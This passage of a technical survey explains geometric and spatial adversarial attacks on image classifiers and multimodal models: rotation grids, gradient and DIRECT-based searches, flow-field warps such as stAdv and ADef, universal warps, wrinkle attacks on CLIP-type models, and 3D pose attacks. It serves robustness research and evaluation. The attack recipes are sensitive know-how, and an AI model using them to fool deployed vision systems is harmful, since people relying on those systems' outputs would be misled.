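Gradient ascent starts at a random angle and shift. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each of the three parameters and moves each one in the direction that raises the loss, with a step size of 1% of the parameter's range. If a step takes a parameter outside its allowed range, the search moves it back to the nearest limit. The search takes 200 steps and requires access to the network's weights.

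Grid search tries all 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations of shifts and angles, with the angles two degrees apart, and succeeds if any of them produces a wrong answer.

Worst-of-k draws k random transformations from the box and keeps the one with the highest loss. With k = 1 it is a single random transformation, and as k grows it approaches an exhaustive search. Like grid search, it needs only query access.

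The table gives the accuracy that remained on networks with standard training:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80% | 66.17% | 60.42% |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98% | 24.71% | 44.98% |
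| Grid, both | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

These networks date from the late 2010s, so their scores matter less now than the ranking of the attacks. On photographs, 200 gradient steps were about as effective as a single random transformation, and on CIFAR-10 they were slightly less effective. Trying ten random transformations worked much better on all three collections and required no knowledge of the weights.

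The grid's shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart, so the search can miss a picture that the model misclassifies only at an untested shift, such as 6 pixels. The true worst-case accuracy is therefore at most 31.42% and may be lower.

### Why the gradient gets stuck

Following a gradient uphill reliably finds the highest point if the surface is concave, like a single dome. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of randomly chosen images against rotation angle and horizontal shift. They found many peaks, most of them low. MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is almost zero and so barely guides the search.

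Suppose a photograph has a loss of 0.1 when upright, a small peak of 0.4 at 5 degrees, a dip at 10 and a peak of 3.0 at 22. A search that climbs the loss from 3 degrees stops at 5, where the network still classifies the photograph correctly. To reach the wrong answer at 22, the search must start beyond the dip. When Engstrom and colleagues marked the angles that fool a network for 50 ImageNet photographs, they saw scattered bands with correct answers in between.

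Noise attacks also maximize a loss that isn't concave, but in practice the local maxima they reach have similar values, so it matters little which one the search finds. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient search does worse on spatial attacks because they have so few parameters. A search that stalls at a low loss will often find a way to increase it if it has 268,203 directions to try, but with three directions there may be none. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (Theau and Ducoffe, 2026) reports the same failure of gradient search in a vision system for landing aircraft.

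The comparison slightly disadvantages the gradient attack, which, as described, makes only one climb from one random start. Ten climbs from ten random starts would do at least as well as ten random guesses if the attacker kept the best picture seen along the way. But they would need up to 2,000 gradient computations, and most of the benefit might come from the starting points.

### What ten guesses are worth

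Suppose 20% of the allowed transformations fool the network on a certain photograph. One random try fails with probability 0.8, and ten independent tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

If only 1% of transformations fool the network, an attacker who tries ten at random has about a 10% chance of finding one that works, and needs 299 tries for a 95% chance.

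The table shows that some photographs are more vulnerable than others. One random transformation left 63.39% accuracy on ImageNet. If every photograph were equally likely to fail, ten tries would leave about 1% (0.6339¹⁰), but they left 47.83%. Some photographs fail under almost any allowed transformation, and others under few or none. Likewise, in Engstrom and colleagues' grid search, most images had few transformations that fooled the model, but a significant fraction failed at 20% or more of the grid points.

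Random guessing is thus a cheap and effective attack on fragile images but a poor way to show that an image is safe. On ImageNet, the grid fooled the network on a further 16% of images that had survived ten guesses. (For training, where a full grid would take too long, Engstrom and colleagues settle for the worst of ten.)

### Cropping and black corners

Cropping does not appear to be the main cause of these failures. In the black-canvas test described earlier, where nothing leaves the frame, the grid search still reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55%.

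Cropping may still play a part in some failures. Under shifts alone, the CIFAR-10 network scored 83.38% on padded pictures and 66.17% on unpadded ones. But the ImageNet network scored lower with padding, at 28.03% compared with 60.42% without it. Engstrom and colleagues retrained the networks on the padded pictures, so each comparison is between different networks and small differences mean little.

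The black wedges left by a rotation could also confuse a network that never saw them in training. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps by mirroring the image. Under the grid search, a standard network's accuracy was 5.37% with mirrored edges and 8.08% with black ones, so the wedges can't be the main cause of its errors.

### Dividing rectangles

A grid is practical with three parameters. Adding five scales and five shears raises the 775 combinations to 19,375, and testing 31 values for each of the six affine parameters would require about 888 million. Wang and colleagues' tool, GeoRobust, concentrates its queries where a failure looks likely. It builds on DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", a search method that Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman published in 1993. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026)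 explains that DIRECT needs only the values of the function it minimises. An attacker can therefore run it without the network's weights, though GeoRobust does need the scores behind each answer.

DIRECT assumes that there is a limit to how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin changes by at most K per degree, and is 2 in the middle of an interval that extends 10 degrees either way. Then it is at least 2 − 10K throughout the interval. If K is 0.1, the margin is at least 1, so no angle in the interval fools the network. K is called a Lipschitz constant. Computing the smallest valid K for a neural network is intractable in general, so DIRECT considers all positive values of K at once.

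Here is how this works for rotations of up to 30 degrees, with invented margins. The search begins by measuring the margin at the centres of three equal intervals, and finds 2.0 at −20°, 3.0 at 0° and 1.8 at 20°. All three intervals have the same width, so the one around 20° is the most promising whatever K is. The search cuts it into three and measures at the two new centres, finding 2.4 at 13.3° and 1.5 at 26.7°. It now has intervals of two widths:

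| Centre | Reach either way | Margin at centre | Lowest possible margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | 10° | 2.0 | 2.0 − 10K |
| 0° | 10° | 3.0 | 3.0 − 10K |
| 13.3° | 3.3° | 2.4 | 2.4 − 3.3K |
| 20° | 3.3° | 1.8 | 1.8 − 3.3K |
| 26.7° | 3.3° | 1.5 | 1.5 − 3.3K |

The interval around 26.7° has the lowest possible margin if K is below 0.075, and the interval around −20° does if K is above 0.075. Both are "potentially optimal", so the search divides both. None of the other three has the lowest possible margin for any value of K, so the search leaves them for a later round.

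With several parameters, the intervals become boxes. Each round divides at least one box of the largest remaining size, so the search, unlike gradient ascent, keeps returning to neglected regions while it refines the good ones. GeoRobust, a version by Wang and colleagues, divides several boxes of each size per round, because a graphics processor can evaluate many pictures at once, and stops cutting a box after a set number of divisions.

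One test used a ResNet-50 with 74% accuracy on unaltered photographs and allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. Accuracy fell to 46% under both GeoRobust and a fine grid search, and to 49% under random search. GeoRobust needed about 4.5 seconds per image.

### What the guarantee covers

With no limit on the number of cuts, DIRECT would keep dividing every box, and the best margin found would approach the true minimum, provided that the margin changes continuously with the parameters. Wang and colleagues prove that bilinear interpolation is Lipschitz continuous, which is a stronger condition, so the whole system is Lipschitz continuous if the network is.

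A test has to stop at some point, however. Their theorem limits the distance between the best margin found and the true minimum after T rounds:

gap < K · (T + 1)^(−1/n)

n is the number of parameters, and K now refers to parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With four parameters, a gap ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If K were 10, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 could take 100 million rounds. GeoRobust usually does far better than this worst case, but the tester can't tell how much better, because K is unknown.

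To get an answer sooner, GeoRobust estimates K from the steepest slope between the points it has tried. It then subtracts the largest drop that this slope would allow within the current best box. If the result is above zero, Wang and colleagues count the image as "verified", which is too strong a word. If the margin is 2.0 at 20 degrees and 2.1 at 26.7, the observed slope is 0.015 per degree, but the margin could still fall below zero at 23. The true minimum may also lie in a different box.

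When a search finds a transformation that fools the network, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on the transformed image. Finding none makes a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Vision transformers in the worst case

Most networks discussed so far are convolutional. A vision transformer (ViT) instead cuts the picture into square patches and computes how each patch relates to all the others. Wang and colleagues ran GeoRobust on 18 ImageNet classifiers of both kinds, with the same limits on rotation, shift and scale. The table shows ten of them:

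| Network | Parameters (millions) | No attack | Worst transformation found | "Verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
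| Swin (transformer) | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT (transformer) | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT (transformer) | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

Transformers gave no general protection. The best one lost 20 points, and four others in the table did worse than a ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters as they do. These figures aren't comparable with the 31.42% from Engstrom and colleagues' grid, because the attack spaces differ.

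Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters tend to be more robust. The large ViT and large BEiT do beat their smaller versions, but the pattern is weak across designs. ResNet-50 has only four million more parameters than ResNet-34 but scores 43 points higher under attack. The study used ready-made networks and so didn't control for differences in training, which may explain the gap. Training may also explain why BEiT, which learned partly by filling in hidden patches, did so much better than an ordinary ViT.

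For Swin, the last two columns differ by 21 points. On about a fifth of the images, GeoRobust neither found a transformation that fooled the model nor met its own rather lenient standard for calling the image safe.

### Newer models and average scores

More recent results tend to be averages over a set of transformations, so they don't measure the worst case that a search looks for. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, trained networks to rely on the same part of the object before and after a flip or rotation. Average accuracy on transformed ImageNet photographs rose by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and by 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network. A flip or rotation can also make a vision transformer rely on a different part of the picture, even when its answer stays the same. On the paper's measure of how consistently the evidence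 moves with the picture, a vision transformer improved from 0.14 to 0.27.

Average accuracy over random transformations is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker, who can search for the worst one. In Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet tests, training on random rotations and shifts raised accuracy by about five percentage points on random transformations but only 1.5 on the worst ones.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Each model saw a photograph turned counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and had to choose the correct angle from those four. People had first checked the doubtful photographs and removed those without a clear upright position, such as a table seen from above. The table gives accuracy on the set of 50 photographs for which a human comparison exists, where guessing would score 25%.

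| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95% | 57% | 3% | 15% |

Most of the models recognised upright pictures reliably, and all but Qwen usually recognised upside-down ones, but they had trouble telling the two sideways positions apart. When Niu and colleagues asked only whether pictures were rotated clockwise or counter-clockwise, GPT-4o answered "counter-clockwise" for 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise pictures and 259 of the 300 clockwise ones. Extra training on 1,000 other photographs raised Qwen's accuracy on upside-down pictures to about 80%, but its scores for the two sideways positions kept fluctuating, with one rising as the other fell.

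RotBench tests whether a model can name the angle of rotation, which is a different task from recognising the object, so these figures are not evidence that rotation attacks work on GPT-5. A model that represented a horse identically at every angle would be immune to rotation attacks but would do no better than chance on RotBench. A model can also recognise a sideways horse without being able to say which way it has turned.

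The table also reports averages, so it doesn't show worst-case accuracy even on the task it measures. GPT-5's mean over the four positions is 70%. If a tester picked the worst of the four for each photograph, the score could be no higher than 41%, its result at 90 degrees, and it would be lower if different photographs failed at different angles. Testing only right angles may also overstate the models' ability. Niu and colleagues note that real pictures tilt by arbitrary amounts, and the models did worse when they had to choose from a finer set of angles.

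Niu and colleagues recovered some of the missing ability by turning each picture to all four positions, asking for the rotation of each copy separately, subtracting the rotation they had added and taking a majority vote. One of the four copies is always upright and another is upside down, and GPT-4o usually gets these two right. Its accuracy on pictures turned by 270 degrees rose from 21% to 86%. The method takes four queries per picture and works only if the picture has been turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.

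There is less evidence on CLIP-type models, which learn to match pictures with captions. Niu and colleagues cite *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* (2025) among work suggesting that models combining images and text are sensitive to rotations, flips and blurs. Such findings are a reason to run a worst-case search on these models, but not a substitute for doing so.

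*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if one picture is a rotated copy of another, using Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In its written reasoning about the familiar letter C, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the letter before confirming the rotation. This suggests that the model relies on recognizing the character, which would help little with an unfamiliar script. Adding labelled examples to the prompt, or a chart of one character at four angles, helped somewhat but didn't make the models reliable. With the labelled examples, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still didn't identify a single true rotation.

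## Deformations that move each pixel separately

Unlike an affine map, a flow field lets an attacker bend one stroke of a digit and leave the rest in place. A flow field has two numbers per pixel, so a 28-by-28 image needs 1,568 numbers, far too many for grid search. Most attackers who use flow fields follow a gradient instead, even though that method worked badly for angles.

### stAdv

The best-known attack of this kind is stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, built for an attacker who has the network's weights and wants a particular wrong label t. It works as follows:

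1. Give each pixel of the new picture a displacement (Δu, Δv). This points back to the place in the original where the pixel's content comes from.
2. Fill in the new picture by bilinear interpolation, so that the gradient of the loss reaches every displacement.
3. Compute a misclassification loss, which is the highest score among all labels other than t, minus the score for t, or zero if that difference is negative. If a network scores a photograph 7 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", and "dog" is the target, the loss is 3. It drops to zero once "dog" has caught up.
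4. Compute a penalty on the differences between neighbouring displacements.
5. Adjust all the displacements to reduce the sum of the two, with the penalty multiplied by a weight λ.

In symbols, with ω for the flow field, the attack is

minimise L_adv(ω) + λ · L_flow(ω)

L_flow(ω) = Σ over pixels p, Σ over neighbours q of p, √((Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)²)

Xiao and colleagues set λ to 0.05 and minimised the sum with L-BFGS. This standard optimiser uses its most recent gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. It also shortens each step until the step lowers the sum.

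The attack made each of three MNIST networks output the chosen label for at least 99.95% of digits, and two CIFAR-10 networks do so for 99.56% and 98.84% of photographs. The displacements were largest near edges, where small movements have the most effect. In one photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, whether the target was "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat".

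### A 20-pixel shift costs nothing

The penalty is meant to keep the picture looking natural, but it measures only how differently neighbouring pixels move. If every pixel moves 20 places to the right, the penalty is zero. The table gives the penalty, calculated from the formula, for four flows on a 299-by-299 picture.

| Flow | Penalty L_flow | Largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shifts by 20 pixels | 0 | 20 pixels |
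| One pixel moves by 0.1, the rest stay | 0.8 | 0.1 pixels |
| Rotation by 1 degree | about 6,200 | about 3.7 pixels |
| Adjacent pixels move 0.3 in opposite directions | about 214,000 | 0.3 pixels |

Smoothness and small displacement are therefore different constraints. The smoothness penalty is lower for a 20-pixel shift than for moving one point by a tenth of a pixel, while a limit on displacement would rule out the shift and allow the jitter in the last row. The penalty also differs greatly between rotations and shifts, although people accept small amounts of both.

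The penalty also measures smoothness somewhat loosely. Along a row of pixels, a sudden jump of one pixel is penalized as much as ten steps of a tenth of a pixel each, because the formula adds up the lengths of the differences. If it added up their squares, the ten small steps would receive a tenth of the penalty for the single jump.

In practice, stAdv need not produce 20-pixel shifts, because a search that starts from the unmoved picture will usually find a fooling flow long before it gets that far. But an appendix to *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* contains a hint that digits do drift. On MNIST, the typical displacement was about six times the corresponding measure of neighbour differences, whereas on ImageNet-type photographs it was smaller than that measure. Neighbouring pixels in the digits must therefore have moved largely together, as they would in a slight shift. A slow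 bend across the whole digit would give a similar ratio, so the figures don't show which of the two occurred.

### Can people see the warp?

Xiao and colleagues also tested their images on people, which few papers on spatial attacks do. They prepared 600 ImageNet-style images and recruited 93 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each trial showed an original and its warped copy side by side for two seconds, then gave the participant unlimited time to choose the more realistic one. Each participant could do at most 50 trials.

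Over 2,740 answers, participants chose the warped copy 47.01% of the time, plus or minus 1.96 points. Random guessing would give 50%, which is just outside that margin. People therefore probably noticed something, though very little, and the paper's phrase "almost indistinguishable" is fair for a two-second look.

Participants in the study judged realism and did not name the object, so the result only indirectly supports the claim that warping preserves the label. A picture that looks almost identical to a photograph of a jeep presumably still shows a jeep. The study also compared warped pictures only with their originals, not with pictures altered by a noise attack, so it does not show that warps are harder to see than noise, though later work sometimes cites it as proof of this. The paper's evidence for that claim is a set of example images, in which the warped pictures do look cleaner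 than the noisy ones.

### Against networks trained on noise

Xiao and colleagues then tested three attacks on networks adversarially trained with projected gradient descent (PGD), a noise attack that takes many small gradient steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. FGSM is a one-step noise attack, and C&W searches for the smallest noise that fools the network.

| PGD-trained network | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
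|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 2.96% | 48.38% |
| MNIST, model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 49.82% |
| MNIST, model C | 2.1% | 0.98% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.19% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

Warps succeeded far more often than noise, which fits the earlier finding that robustness to one kind of attack carries over poorly to the other. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the paper doesn't make clear whether the images were computed using the defended networks' weights or on undefended networks. The low scores for noise suggest undefended networks. When Zhang and Wang aimed a 20-step noise attack of the same size directly at a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 44.9%, a much bigger loss than the 14% to 23% here. The comparison isn't exact, because their attack counted any wrong label as a success.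 But if the images were computed on undefended networks, stAdv's figures are lower than an attacker with the defended network's weights would achieve.

A defence that needs less computation blurs the picture before classification by replacing each pixel with the average of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood. On CIFAR-10, blurring the warped pictures brought accuracy back to 45.12% for one network and 50.12% for the other. Xiao and colleagues compare this with about 70% for FGSM noise and about 80% for C&W noise. When the attacker knew about the blur and included it in the network under attack, stAdv succeeded nearly 100% of the time.

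### ADef and the straight-line estimate

stAdv weighs distortion against misclassification. Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018), in *ADef*, looked for the smallest deformation that changes the answer, and they did it with repeated straight-line estimates.

Take the score of a rival label minus the score of the correct one, and call it the gap. It is negative as long as the network is right. For each pixel, ADef computes how fast the gap would rise if that pixel's content moved a little in each direction. This rate is the network's sensitivity to the pixel's value multiplied by the image gradient at that point, so it is close to zero in flat regions. ADef then assumes that these rates stay constant and solves for the flow with the smallest sum of squared displacements that would bring the gap to zero:

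displacement at pixel p = (−gap / sum of all squared rates) × rate at p

Suppose the gap is −2 and only two pixels matter. Moving the first to the right raises the gap by 3 per pixel of movement, and moving the second upwards raises it by 1. The squared rates add up to 10, so each pixel moves by its rate times 2/10, which is 0.6 to the right for the first and 0.2 upwards for the second. The gap should then rise by 0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2, which brings it to zero.

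Because the network isn't linear, the first estimated deformation usually doesn't change the label, so ADef warps the picture, recomputes the rates and repeats until it does. It also smooths the flow with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over nearby pixels, then rescales the flow so that the estimate still reaches zero.

Alaifari and colleagues measure a deformation by its longest displacement. Shifting the whole image by 20 pixels therefore has size 20, whereas stAdv's penalty for it is zero. They point out that this measure isn't a distance between images, because different deformations can produce the same image. For example, pixels can move any distance within a blank sky without changing the picture.

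On ImageNet, ADef fooled Inception-v3, a convolutional network, on 98.94% of the photographs that the network had classified correctly, counting only flows that moved no pixel more than 3 places. The longest displacement averaged 0.60 pixels, and four rounds were typically enough. Heavier smoothing made the attack harder:

| Width of the smoothing filter (standard deviation, pixels) | Success | Average longest displacement |
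|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 99.12% | 0.53 pixels |
| 1 | 98.94% | 0.60 pixels |
| 2 | 95.91% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 | 86.66% | 0.96 pixels |
| 8 | 67.54% | 1.17 pixels |

The 3-pixel limit is partly responsible for the drop. Alaifari and colleagues note that it may be too strict for very smooth flows, which can move pixels further without looking odd. A limit on displacement doesn't distinguish a gentle bend from a ragged one, whereas stAdv's penalty measures how smooth the flow is but not how far it moves pixels.

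ADef did much worse against PGD-trained MNIST networks, succeeding on only 6.67% and 20.35% of digits. These rates are below stAdv's 28% to 50%, but the gap is smaller between networks with the same layers, where ADef's 20.35% compares with stAdv's 28.13% on Xiao and colleagues' model C. ADef also had a displacement limit that stAdv lacked. Surprisingly, networks trained against ADef resisted it less well than the PGD-trained ones, failing on 54.16% and 45.07% of digits. Alaifari and colleagues call for the same test on ImageNet before anyone draws conclusions, which seems right for a result on two small digit networks.

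### A budget for displacement

Zhang and Wang criticise stAdv's penalty for a practical reason. A weight of 0.05 doesn't tell anyone how strong the attack is, so two laboratories can't use it to compare their networks. They also found L-BFGS too expensive for adversarial training. Their cap on the longest displacement solves the first problem, and a simpler search solves the second:

1. Start from a random flow within the cap.
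2. Compute the gradient of the loss for every displacement.
3. Keep each gradient's direction but set its length to one, so that all pixels take steps of equal size.
4. Move every displacement 0.15 pixels in its own direction, and shorten any that now exceeds the cap.
5. Repeat for 20 steps, always warping the original picture with the accumulated flow.

The last point matters because each additional warp blurs the picture a little more. With a cap of 0.3 pixels, the attack cut a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%.

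A cap allows any distortion up to a fixed limit, while a penalty counts all distortion against the attacker but sets no fixed limit. A cap is better for measuring robustness because others can check a result such as "95.6% falls to 0.1% at 0.3 pixels". However, it does not prevent jagged flows, and Zhang and Wang concede that pictures look less like the originals as the cap approaches one pixel. An evaluator can also impose a cap and a penalty together.

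### One warp for every picture

The attacks described so far compute a new flow for each image. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations*, looked for one flow and one noise pattern that would work on nearly all images. Such an attack is called universal, and it lets the attacker compute the change beforehand and then apply it to any image.

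GUAP trains a small generator network that turns random numbers into a flow and a noise pattern. The method rescales both to stay within set limits, warps a batch of training pictures with the flow, adds the noise, and adjusts the generator to raise the target network's loss. A picture that is already badly misclassified can have a very large loss and dominate the average, so GUAP uses the logarithm of one plus the loss, which favors fooling many pictures over fooling one thoroughly.

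Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and tested on 50,000 others. Against VGG19, an older convolutional network, noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value changed the network's answer on 94.80% of the test photographs. Adding the shared flow raised this to 99.24%. Most of the effect evidently comes from the noise, whose limit of 0.04 is somewhat above the common 8/255 (about 0.031). With noise of up to 0.03, the combination still reached 97.00%, so the flow let the attacker use less noise.

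GUAP's limit on the flow, 0.1 in these tests, has the same weakness as stAdv's penalty. Zhang and colleagues explain it as a limit on how far a pixel's content can move, but their formula bounds the typical difference between neighbouring displacements, so a uniform shift of any size would satisfy it. The rescaling could even encourage such shifts. The generator's raw displacements all lie between 0 and 1. If they are all close to 0.5 and neighbours differ by about 0.01, the program multiplies every displacement by ten to reach the limit, which moves the whole picture about five pixels both horizontally and vertically. The published results don't make clear whether the trained flows did this.

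Zhang and colleagues found that the distortion became noticeable in pictures with straight lines once the limit rose above 0.1, while other pictures could be warped more before it showed. No single limit therefore hides the warps equally well in every picture.

### Why does the gradient work here?

Engstrom and colleagues found that using 200 gradient steps to choose a rotation and shift lowered accuracy on photographs about as much as picking one at random. With flows, 20 steps brought CIFAR-10 accuracy almost to zero. Zhang and Wang note this difference but don't test what causes it.

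Engstrom and colleagues suspected that gradient search failed on rotations because it had too few directions to move in. That is one possible explanation for why it works on flows, which give the search 2,048 numbers to adjust on a CIFAR-10 picture instead of three.

Distance is the other possible explanation. Rotating a large photograph by 30 degrees moves its corners more than 100 pixels, and the loss rises and falls many times along the way. A flow that moves each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels stays close enough to the original that a straight-line estimate of the loss is still roughly right. ADef's success on ImageNet in about four rounds fits this explanation well.

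Both may be true, and the experiments described here can't separate them, because the flows had more parameters and also moved pixels less. In ADef's smoothing table, success fell as smoothing increased and left the flow less freedom, but this could be because the search got stuck or because fewer smooth flows within 3 pixels fool the network. A better test would hold the longest displacement fixed and vary only the number of parameters, for example by moving a coarse mesh of control points and then a finer one. It would also need an independent search to find failures that the gradient search missed.

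Liang and colleagues attributed unreliable gradients to rubber-like warps. Their warps were random, and they used the gradients to adjust added noise, so their finding isn't relevant to this question.

There is also a weaker sense of "works" here than in the rotation experiments, where a grid search could show what the gradient had missed. No such grid exists for 2,048 numbers. On an undefended network this hardly matters, since an attack that leaves 0.1% accuracy can't be much improved. On a defended network that still gets half its pictures right, nobody can tell from the gradient search alone whether the remaining half is safe. (Mathematical certificates address that question.)

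### Newer flows and newer targets

Later attacks have mostly kept the flow and changed the optimiser or the region. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) replaces L-BFGS with Adam, the usual optimiser for training networks, and adds the goal of making the warped image produce a chosen explanation map, a heat map meant to show which parts of an image the network relied on. *SSTA* (2023) confines the flow to the most eye-catching region of the image. *STBA* (2024) warps only the fine detail and estimates the gradient from queries, so the attacker doesn't need the weights.

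stAdv's formula was still in use in 2026. *ARMOR* (2026) includes a flow with a smoothness penalty among the attacks it combines against classifiers that separate real images from fake ones. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) brings warps to radar images, with a thin-plate spline in place of a free flow. The attacker moves a set of control points, and a formula modelled on the bending of a thin metal sheet fills in the movement between them. *AutoFFS* (2026) uses the same machinery for a peaceful purpose, planning facial feminisation surgery. It deforms a patient's scan smoothly until a group of classifiers assigns it to the target class, and here the change of label is the whole point.

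The most direct test on models that combine images and language is *When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which imitates wrinkles in paper or cloth. The method builds an imaginary height map from ripples of three sizes, each fading with distance from a randomly placed centre, and moves every pixel in proportion to the local slope. A short list of numbers, including the ripples' strength, frequency and decay, controls the full flow field. A genetic algorithm searches for effective values by keeping the best candidates of each generation, then mixing and mutating them, and it needs only the model's outputs. It ranks any candidate that fools the model above all those that don't, and among the successful ones it favours pictures that still resemble the original.

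Hu and colleagues optimised the wrinkles on 300 photographs against four CLIP-type models. They then tested the same pictures on models that write captions and answer questions, including LLaVA-1.6 and BLIP-2. They report that performance dropped significantly on all these tasks, and by more than under earlier attacks with shadows and light. The wrinkles also brighten and darken the surface, so the drop isn't due to movement alone. GPT-4o, rather than people, rated how natural the pictures looked. The models they name date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a good reason to test wrinkles on current systems but doesn't show how those systems would perform.

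## Changing the three-dimensional pose of an object or camera

All the attacks described so far rearrange what a photograph already shows, but a change of pose can bring new surfaces into view. If a camera moves from the front of a parked school bus to its side, for example, no flow field can turn the first picture into the second, because the first contains no pixels of the side.

Moving a camera even slightly can reveal an object that was hidden. A camera with a focal length of 800 pixels shows a point X metres to its right and Z metres ahead at column 800·X/Z, counted from the centre of the picture. A lamp post 1 metre to the right and 4 metres ahead appears at column 200. A door handle 2 metres to the right and 8 metres ahead would appear at the same column, so the post hides it. If the camera moves half a metre to the right, the post appears at column 100 (800 × 0.5/4) and the handle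 at column 150 (800 × 1.5/8). The handle is now visible, but its colour cannot be determined from the old picture.

There are exceptions. When a flat sign is seen from a new angle, its image changes according to the eight-parameter perspective map described earlier. A camera that turns on the spot reveals nothing new except at the border of the image, because whatever hid the door handle before still hides it. Rolling the camera about its line of sight rotates the picture, so the rotations in earlier sections are a special case of a pose change.

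### From pose to loss

Six numbers describe an object's pose: three angles and three distances. Yaw turns a bus to face left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll leans it onto its side. The distances place it sideways, vertically and in depth. If w stands for all six, the attack is

choose w to maximise L(f(render(w)), y)

The renderer starts from a mesh, a list of triangles that make up the object's surface. It rotates and shifts every corner v of every triangle,

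v′ = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll · v + t

and projects the triangles onto the image. Where several triangles overlap, it keeps the nearest one and computes its colour from the texture and the light. The classifier f then scores the image I, and the scores give the loss. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂I · ∂I/∂w

The derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels can be computed from the network, as in a noise attack. The derivative of the pixels with respect to the pose is harder to get. As the edge of a yellow bus slides across a pixel, an ordinary renderer switches that pixel from yellow to the background colour in one jump, which has no derivative. An attacker can use a renderer that smooths the jump, estimate the gradient by changing each pose parameter slightly and measuring the loss, or use a search method that needs no gradients.

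Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, ignore the jumps. They assume matte surfaces and distant lights, so a triangle's brightness depends on how it faces the light. Moving one corner slightly tilts the triangle, which changes its brightness and therefore the loss, and each of these steps has an exact derivative. The same method gives gradients for the lighting, which they describe with 49 numbers per colour channel.

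An attack usually took fewer than ten steps. Denting a banana changed a ResNet-101's classification from "banana" with 99% confidence to "slug" with 91%. Dents computed for five views of an object fooled the network on only 3.6% of other views, compared with 64.2% for lighting. Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on rendered attacks improves recognition of real photographs. A standard network recognised 4.6% of their photographs of oranges under projected light patterns. Adding 100 rendered images with random lighting to its training data raised this to 40.4%, and adding 100 with adversarial lighting raised it to 65.8%.

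The method ignores surfaces that appear or disappear, so it can't handle large changes of pose. Liu and colleagues leave "adversarial poses" to future work.

### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over pose directly in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the 30 best, each from an ImageNet class. Most were vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. The main target was Inception-v3, which recognised 83.23% of renderings from ordinary angles and 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

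They then chose poses at random, with any yaw, pitch and roll and with the object's centre anywhere in the camera's view over a wide range of distances. For the median object, Inception-v3 was right in only 3.09% of poses. Dim or bright light made little difference. Across the 30 objects, the network gave 990 of its 1,000 labels at least once. Its median confidence was 0.21 when wrong and 0.41 when right, but it made some errors with very high confidence.

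Alcorn and colleagues tested how small a movement can fool a vision system. They took 100 correctly recognised poses of each object and changed one parameter at a time, trying 100 random values. The table gives medians.

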